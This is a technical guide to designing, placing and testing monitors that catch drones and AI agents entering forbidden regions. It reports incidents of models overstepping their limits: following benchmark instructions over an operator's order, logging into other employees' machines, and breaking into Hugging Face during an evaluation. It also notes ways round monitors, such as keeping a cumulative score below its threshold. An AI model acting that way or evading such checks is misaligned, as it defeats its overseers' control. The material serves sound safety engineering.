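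The operator can sometimes avoid alarms by changing the task. Geuther and colleagues limited drones to 5 metres per second and a height of 30 metres for a planned competition in a 50-by-50-metre area whose nearest edge was about 27 metres from the hard boundary. Test flights within the area at those limits caused few warnings and no terminations.

### Logging, asking and blocking

For a software agent, the corresponding responses are to log an action, hold it for approval or block it. If the payroll server is off limits, the monitor could record any login to the payroll network, require a person's approval before the agent obtains a token for the server, and block any connection to the server. An agent may have good reasons to log in to the network, so blocking it at that stage would stop a lot of legitimate work.

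A proxy that checks the host before allowing each connection has no stopping distance, so it can block at the edge of the forbidden region. The outer alarm lines still help if the agent finds a route around the proxy, because the operator will have seen the login or the token request. But a line that only logs can't replace the block, because the agent may enter the server before anyone reads the log.

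The approval line is the hardest to place. Each request takes someone's time, and people who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully. The designer should therefore reserve approval requests for actions that are both uncertain and hard to undo. Each request should state what the action would do, as in Hossain and colleagues' best-performing interface.

Safeguard's treatment of missing evidence also suits the innermost line. If the proxy crashes, it should refuse connections. Someone can investigate a missing log entry about an ordinary login later.

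### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can have a low error rate and still raise mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose 100 of a million runs violate the rule. A monitor with 95% recall catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 runs, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are true.

Improving recall enough to catch all 100 violations would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

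A second check on the flagged runs can also reduce false alarms. The table compares two hypothetical checks that each confirm 90% of the true alarms. One wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, and the other wrongly confirms 50%.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check confirms 5% of false alarms | 86 | 500 | 15% |
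| Second check confirms 50% of false alarms | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the better second check reduces total review time from 841 hours to 49. It also rejects nine or ten real violations, so the system misses about 14 instead of 5.

The 5% and 50% are error rates on runs that set off false alarms in the first monitor, and these runs may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. A language model that wrongly confirms 5% of ordinary harmless runs could wrongly confirm far more of these, especially if it reads the same record as the first monitor. The designer should therefore measure the second check on false alarms the first monitor has actually raised, and give it different evidence. If the first monitor reads tool calls, for example, the second could read the proxy's list of connections.

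### Requiring two samples in a row

An error rate of 1% per sample is much worse than 1% per run. If a harmless run has 100 samples with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after two successive samples place the agent inside the region. The chance that any given pair of successive samples is wrong in both is 0.01%, so the chance of a false alarm during the run falls to about 1%.

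Requiring two samples makes the monitor miss every visit shorter than the sampling interval T, because such a visit can't contain two samples. The monitor detects a visit of length d between T and 2T with probability d/T − 1. If it samples once a minute, it has a 50% chance of detecting a 90-second visit, which a single-sample rule would always catch. Only visits of at least two minutes are certain to trigger the alarm, and the alarm comes a minute later than it would under a single-sample rule.

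Errors are often correlated. For example, buildings can reflect GPS signals and shift a drone's reported position for several samples in a row. If half of all wrong samples are followed by another wrong one, two consecutive samples are both wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 0.01%, and the rule misses short visits with little benefit.

A monitor that needs two suspicious samples to raise an alarm can still catch most of the short visits that a single sample would catch, if it takes the second sample as soon as the first looks suspicious. With regular samples once a minute and a confirming sample one second later, it catches a 6-second visit 8.3% of the time, compared with 10% if one sample is enough and zero if it waits for the next regular sample. However, errors one second apart are more likely to have the same cause, so a different sensor would give better confirmation than a quick repeat.

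### Separate lines for raising and clearing an alarm

A drone that hovers near the alarm line can trigger repeated alarms as its measured position shifts back and forth. To prevent this, the monitor can raise the alarm at one line and clear it only once the drone passes a second line further out. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. With a position error of up to five metres, two reports from a stationary drone can differ by up to ten metres. If the alarm starts at 72.5 metres and clears at 85, the 12.5-metre gap is wide enough that position errors alone can't switch it on and off.

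This reduces the number of alarms without delaying the first one. But if the drone turns back towards the zone before it passes 85 metres, the monitor raises no new alarm. An operator who has dismissed the first alarm could miss the second approach, so the display should keep showing that the alarm is active. For the same reason, a block on a software agent should apply to every forbidden connection, even if the operator receives only one notification.

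### Adding up weak evidence

Some evidence is too weak for an alarm by itself but worrying when it accumulates. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total g. For each observation x, it computes

g<sub>new</sub> = max(0, g<sub>old</sub> + x − k)

and raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. The constant k drains the total, so occasional errors fade away. Suppose x is 1 for a suspicious action and 0 for an ordinary one, with k = 0.1 and h = 1. One suspicious action brings the total to 0.9. A second one raises an alarm if at most eight ordinary actions come between them.

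The method can detect a drone that is a few metres closer to the zone than planned in every report, even if no single report crosses the alarm line. It is unsuitable for definite entries, because with the settings above, a single contact with a forbidden host would leave the total at 0.9 and raise no alarm. An agent could also keep the total below the threshold forever by taking nine ordinary actions after each suspicious one. A definite entry should therefore trigger an alarm directly, and the total should include only doubtful cases.

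### Scores that fade with the clock

In a cumulative sum, old evidence fades with each new observation, while other monitors reduce its weight as time passes, for example by halving a score every few minutes. The two methods are equivalent on a sensor that reports at a fixed rate. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) argues that they behave very differently on software agents, whose actions may be one second or several minutes apart.

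A simple score from the paper shows why. Each error adds 0.15, the score halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm line is at 0.7. If actions are 1.5 seconds apart, the score loses only 0.7% between them, so errors add up with almost no decay. If actions are 60 seconds apart, the score loses 24% between them. Even if every action is an error, it levels off at 0.15/0.24, or about 0.62, and never reaches the alarm line.

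Modgil discovered the problem through a mistake in an earlier study that scored coding agents with a model of emotions. The study's "frustration" alarm was on almost constantly because the software treated the time between actions as zero, so the score never faded. Modgil then replayed 20 recorded runs of 25 to 59 actions with different intervals between actions. The table compares two alarm rules. The first sounds the alarm at every action with a score of at least 0.7. The second sounds it only when the score rises past 0.7, and can sound it again only after the score has fallen below 0.5.

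| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 (of 20) | Median alarms, every action above the line | Median alarms, upward crossings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same behaviour therefore triggers a constant alarm when the agent acts quickly and no alarm when it acts slowly. To find out how fast agents act, Modgil timed five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on small coding tasks. The median interval was 1.53 seconds and the longest was 15.87 seconds. A corrected version of the paper limits this result to the agent it measured. It cites a companion study in which a commercial coding agent with larger models acted more slowly, and the score never reached its maximum in the shorter sessions.

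Modgil recommends sounding the alarm only when the score crosses the line from below. In a live run of 32 actions, this gave one alarm, although the score was above the line for 25 of the actions. The table shows that this prevents constant alarms but doesn't help at intervals of 30 seconds or more, because the score then rarely reaches the line and there is usually no crossing to report.

If evidence fades with each action, alarms no longer depend on the agent's pace. A cumulative sum with the settings from the earlier example gave identical alarms at all nine intervals Modgil tried, but it raised about 26 alarms in a typical run. Between 9% and 64% of the actions in these runs were errors, and k subtracted only 0.1 per action, so the total usually kept growing. The designer still has to set k above the normal error rate and combine the sum with either a rule for upward crossings or a reset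 after each alarm.

None of this shows when a person should step in. In one run, people marked nine points where they would have intervened. The alarms based on changes in the score matched two of these points, and both matches came from an alarm that sounded through much of the run. The people agreed with one another only slightly more often than would be expected by chance.

### Strict and loose lines on the same monitor

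Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, test how far a designer can reduce false alarms by making the alarm line stricter. They convert recorded runs into a small automaton with one state for each kind of action, such as "search" or "edit", plus a starting state. Their monitor follows a new run through the automaton and raises an alarm if the agent keeps returning to the same states. The alarm also depends on how many different states the agent has visited and whether it is stuck in one.

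The monitor predicts whether the agent will fail its task. On runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, it caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of these runs failed, so flagging every run would have caught every failure with almost the same precision. On another set of coding tasks, SWE-smith, it flagged essentially every run, and only 16% of its alarms were correct.

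Cho and colleagues explain that the automata for SWE-smith and for a set of retail tasks were too coarse to separate failing runs from successful ones. But the number of states can't be the whole explanation, because the retail automaton had 19 states, while one for airline tasks had 18 and gave useful predictions. Useful predictions depend on whether failing and successful runs pass through the states differently.

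They also varied the alarm line on SWE-agent, using only the rate at which the agent returned to earlier states. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures and the 84.3% failure rate.

| Alarm line | Alarms that were correct | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 72% |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 37% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
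| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% |

Cho and colleagues suggest using the strictest line for automatic action, such as resetting the agent, and the loosest for alerting a person. This resembles Safeguard's two outer boundaries, but the loosest line would trigger an alert on 72% of successful runs. Its precision looks high only because so few runs succeeded.

Even the 100% would not hold when violations are rare. The test included only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate at the strictest line could be almost 5%. At that rate, the million runs in the earlier example would produce more than 45,000 false alarms, and with a recall of 11.3%, the monitor would find about 11 of the 100 violations.

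Repetition is also an uncertain sign of trouble. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, successful runs contained more. An agent that contacts a forbidden host once and completes its task may not loop at all. An operator using this method to place an alarm line for entry into a forbidden region would need recorded runs labelled by whether the agent entered it.

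## Testing the monitor and reading its results

The formulas for missed visits assume that the monitor works as designed and that its records arrive as expected. The designer can check how the monitor actually performs with a *replay test*. The designer records some runs in full, removes the detail that the monitor would not receive, runs the monitor on the remaining data, and compares its verdicts with the full record.

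### Running a replay test

The full record has to show visits that the monitor could miss. For the drone, an onboard log of ten positions a second is enough, since a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves only 1.5 metres between positions. For the software agent, the tester needs the network proxy's record of every connection as well as the tool calls. A test based only on tool calls would leave out the connections that scripts open, so it wouldn't count any of those that the monitor missed.

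Real visits to a forbidden region are usually too rare for a test, so the tester has to stage some. The tester can fly the drone across a mock zone in an empty field, and give the software agent tasks that lead it to a harmless decoy host outside the permitted list. The staged visits should cover all the lengths that matter. They measure the monitor's chance of catching a visit, but they don't measure how often agents make one.

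The tester then marks the start and end of every visit in the full record, before seeing the monitor's verdicts. Next, the tester cuts the record down to what the monitor would receive. For the drone, the tester keeps one position every ten seconds, adds the usual position error, and deletes reports where the radio link normally fails. If the link fails behind a hill, the tester should delete the reports from behind that hill, not the same number at random.

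If a log records ten positions a second and the monitor samples once every ten seconds, the tester can replay the log with 100 different starting points for the sampling schedule. The monitor samples a four-second visit in 40 of those replays, so its probability of detecting that visit is 40%. A single replay would show only a hit or a miss. All 100 replays contain the same visit, so the tester should count it only once when calculating the uncertainty.

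Finally, the tester runs the monitor on the reduced record. *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of rogue agents, sets useful rules for this step. The detector receives one step at a time, with no access to later steps, and has to judge each action before the agent carries it out. Only its first flag in each run counts. Otherwise, a detector could get credit for recognising a violation from its aftermath, when a warning would be too late. The 216 test runs also came from incident templates that the developers had not used to build the detectors. A designer should likewise test on runs that were not used to place the alarm line or fit a Markov chain.

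### The measures to report

Suppose a test of the drone monitor contains 400 visits and gives these results.

| Length of visit | Visits | Detected | Detection probability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 40 | 8 | 20% (11–35%) |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 30 | 50% (38–62%) |
| Over 10 seconds | 300 | 300 | 100% (99–100%) |
| All | 400 | 338 | 84.5% (81–88%) |

The monitor's overall recall is 84.5%, but it misses four out of five of the shortest visits, which last two seconds. Overall recall is high because three quarters of the test visits lasted more than ten seconds. If real drones mostly clip corners, so that out of 400 visits 300 last two seconds, 60 last five and only 40 last longer than ten, the same monitor will catch 130, or 32.5%. A new fault can also be hard to notice from overall recall. If a software update made the monitor miss every two-second visit, recall on the test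 would fall only from 84.5% to 82.5%.

The table gives Wilson intervals, which are standard and also work for small samples. With 40 short visits, the true detection probability could be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Narrowing that range to about 15% to 25% would take roughly 250 short visits.

Average detection delay can mislead if it excludes visits the monitor never detects. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replays 48 recorded sequences from AgentDojo, each followed for four tasks. One monitor flagged 31 sequences after an average of 2.68 tasks. Another flagged only 25, but after an average of 2.36 tasks, so it appears faster. If each unflagged sequence is counted as four tasks, its minimum possible delay, both averages are about 3.15. A clearer measure is the share of all visits that the monitor detects within a set time, such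 as ten seconds, a minute or an hour.

The tester should report the average number of false alarms per harmless run. The number per hour is also useful because runs can differ greatly in length. Neither of the two monitors raised a false alarm in 48 sequences without an attack, but with so few sequences the true rate could be as high as 6%.

The tester should also report the share of unknown verdicts, separately for stretches with and without a visit. Otherwise, a monitor could avoid all false alarms by always returning "unknown". Suppose a monitor returns "violated" for 60 of 100 visits, "unknown" for 25 and "clear" for 15. Its detection rate is 60%, but an operator who investigates every unknown verdict may still find the 25 visits marked "unknown", while nobody is likely to check the 15 marked "clear". On harmless runs, each unknown verdict gives the operator something to investigate or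 delays the agent, much as a false alarm does.

### A test on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran a monitor on recordings from published benchmarks. The AgentDojo recordings were 6,680 runs in which someone attacked an agent based on GPT-4o, 1,931 of them successfully, and 123 harmless runs. They also used the 483 attacks in STAC, where a series of ordinary tool calls ends in a harmful one, and 571 records from R-Judge, many of them harmful only because of what the text says.

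The researchers wrote five general rules in temporal logic. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data out
- changing a device or setting

The researchers checked the STAC recordings against these rules with an existing program, MonPoly, and the other two sets with their own scripts. The table shows how often at least one rule flagged a run.

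| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| AgentDojo, office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| STAC | 71.8% | No harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The 95% interval for the 29.3% is 22.0% to 37.8%. The study does not report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common attacks are. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2.4% of alarms would be correct at the AgentDojo rates. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the general rules to choose runs for review, not to block actions.

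These results are little help in judging the value of temporal logic, because the recordings contain almost no approvals. Each AgentDojo run has a single message from the user, so the user can't approve anything later. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 attacks include words of approval before the harmful step. When nobody ever approves a transfer, the rule "no transfer without approval" is equivalent to "no transfer", and a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate.

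None of the three attack sets records timestamps either, so the study can't report detection by length of visit or delay in seconds. It reports timing in tool calls instead. In AgentDojo, a rule flagged 52.4% of successful attacks before the final harmful call and 17.7% at that call, and never flagged the remaining 29.9%. In STAC, a rule flagged only 11.8% of the 483 attacks before the last step.

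A more specific rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. This reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers built two versions of this rule, which gave identical results on the original recordings, so replaying ordinary runs could not distinguish them. When they tampered with the records, one version stopped flagging 94% of the runs it had flagged before, while the other still flagged all of them.

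The study also shows how a small software error can distort a test. The first version treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it accepted tools with "slack" in their names. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Four monitoring programs agreed on all 347 detections in STAC, but they worked from the same converted records, so their agreement could not have revealed an error in the conversion.

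### What a replay cannot show

A recording stays the same whatever the monitor decides. If the monitor would have stopped or warned the agent, the events in the rest of the recording might never have happened.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much a recorded run can show about a new monitor. They replay each run up to the first step where the new monitor would have acted differently. If there is no such step, the recorded outcome also holds for the new monitor. If the new monitor would have ended the run at that step, only earlier harm counts, so the record has to show when the harm occurred. In one test, the lowest upper limit they could certify on the share of harmful runs was 6.4% with this timing and 15.9% without it.

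A monitor that refuses an action and lets the agent try again is harder to test on recorded runs, because the recording doesn't show what the agent would have tried after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested two such monitors on 7,200 recorded runs. The lenient one would have refused an action in 14% of runs and the strict one in 41%. The table shows the estimated share of runs with harm.

| Method | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
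|---|---|---|
| Recording alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treating each refusal as the end of the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Rerunning the agent from the point of refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The recording alone could not show whether either monitor met the 25% limit the researchers had set. Treating refusals as the end of the run would have led to approving the lenient monitor, which failed the live test. The reruns led to the right decision on both monitors, with half as many agent calls as a live test designed to decide the same question. The reruns required a saved copy of the agent's working environment from just before each refusal, so the designer has to plan for them when making the recordings.

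Even reruns can mislead if the agent knows about the monitor. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the monitor in the prompt, agents aborted 181 of 400 runs, more than the replay had predicted. Designers who plan to tell agents about the monitor should therefore also tell them in the test.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) continues a run from a chosen step both with a correction and without one, a comparison that any rerun should include. In one task, replacing a single email near the end led to success in all five reruns, but one in five also succeeded without the replacement. A tester can measure false alarms in the same way by continuing a stopped run several times without the stop and counting how often the agent enters the forbidden region.

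### OpenAI's test of a monitor for whole runs

OpenAI's July 2026 account of the model that posted to GitHub describes a test with similar limits. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. The benchmark's instructions were to open a pull request, and the model followed them instead of OpenAI's order to use only Slack.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The company's existing controls checked one action at a time, so it added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

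To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The account does not include the number of runs, detection rate, delay or false-alarm rate. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat the same action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. The safeguards may therefore not be the reason a rerun has no violation. The situations came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, so the results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

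A model can exceed its limits even in a case rated "low severity". In one missed case, without a good reason, it logged in to other machines belonging to the same user and tried to enter those of other employees. If the rule were a list of permitted hosts, every successful login to an unlisted machine would be a missed visit.

### Alerts that stop nothing

An agent keeps acting after an alert until someone or something stops it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of the alerts and responses.

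| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert | OpenAI takes the affected service offline, and evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not yet know |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Another alert | Staff begin stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 UTC |
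| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |

A test that counted alerts would show that OpenAI detected trouble two weeks before the break-in, but not that the evaluation continued after the first alert and resumed after the second. Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs.

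A tester should measure the time from alert to stop as well as the time from entry to alert. A replay can't measure how quickly people respond to an alert, so the operator can stage a harmless violation without warning the on-call staff and time how long they take to stop the agent.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the claim is little evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted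 on it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a monitor checks n independent runs and reports no violation. If a share p of runs broke the rule and the monitor caught all of them, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ exp(−pn).

If violations occur at rate p, the chance of detecting none in n runs falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Any higher rate would produce at least one detection more than 95% of the time, so if none are detected, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.1%.

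If the monitor detects only a share q of the runs that break the rule, then 3/n is a bound on pq, the rate of *detected* violations. The bound on all violations becomes

3/(nq).

If a monitor catches 10% of violations (q = 0.1) and flags none in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1%. It would be 0.1% if the monitor caught every violation. Thirty of the 3,000 runs could have broken the rule, because the monitor would still have about a 4% chance of missing all 30. To lower the bound to 0.1% with the same monitor, the operator would need 30,000 runs with no flags.

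The value of q should come from a test that uses the kind of visit the operator is worried about. In the drone example, if each violating flight contains one visit, 3,000 clean flights give a bound of 0.1% for visits longer than ten seconds and 0.5% for two-second visits. The 0.5% bound uses the measured detection probability of 20%. At 11%, the lower end of the interval for that probability, the bound is almost 1%.

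Unknown verdicts lower q, because a violating run that gets one does not count as detected. Mistakes in review also lower q. If q is 0.1 before review and staff wrongly dismiss a fifth of the true alarms, q falls to 0.08 and the bound for 3,000 runs rises to 1.25%.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and whether the agent breaks the rule depends only on the task. The operator has then observed only 30 independent cases. Even with perfect detection, up to about 10% of such tasks could lead to a violation.

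OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to the long-running model. Readers can't calculate an upper limit on the share of sessions with violations from that report without knowing the number of sessions and the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor caught half of all violating sessions, the upper limit would be 6% after 100 sessions with no detections and 0.06% after 10,000.

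If the monitor never observes a route, q is zero, and no number of clean runs can put an upper bound on how often agents use it.
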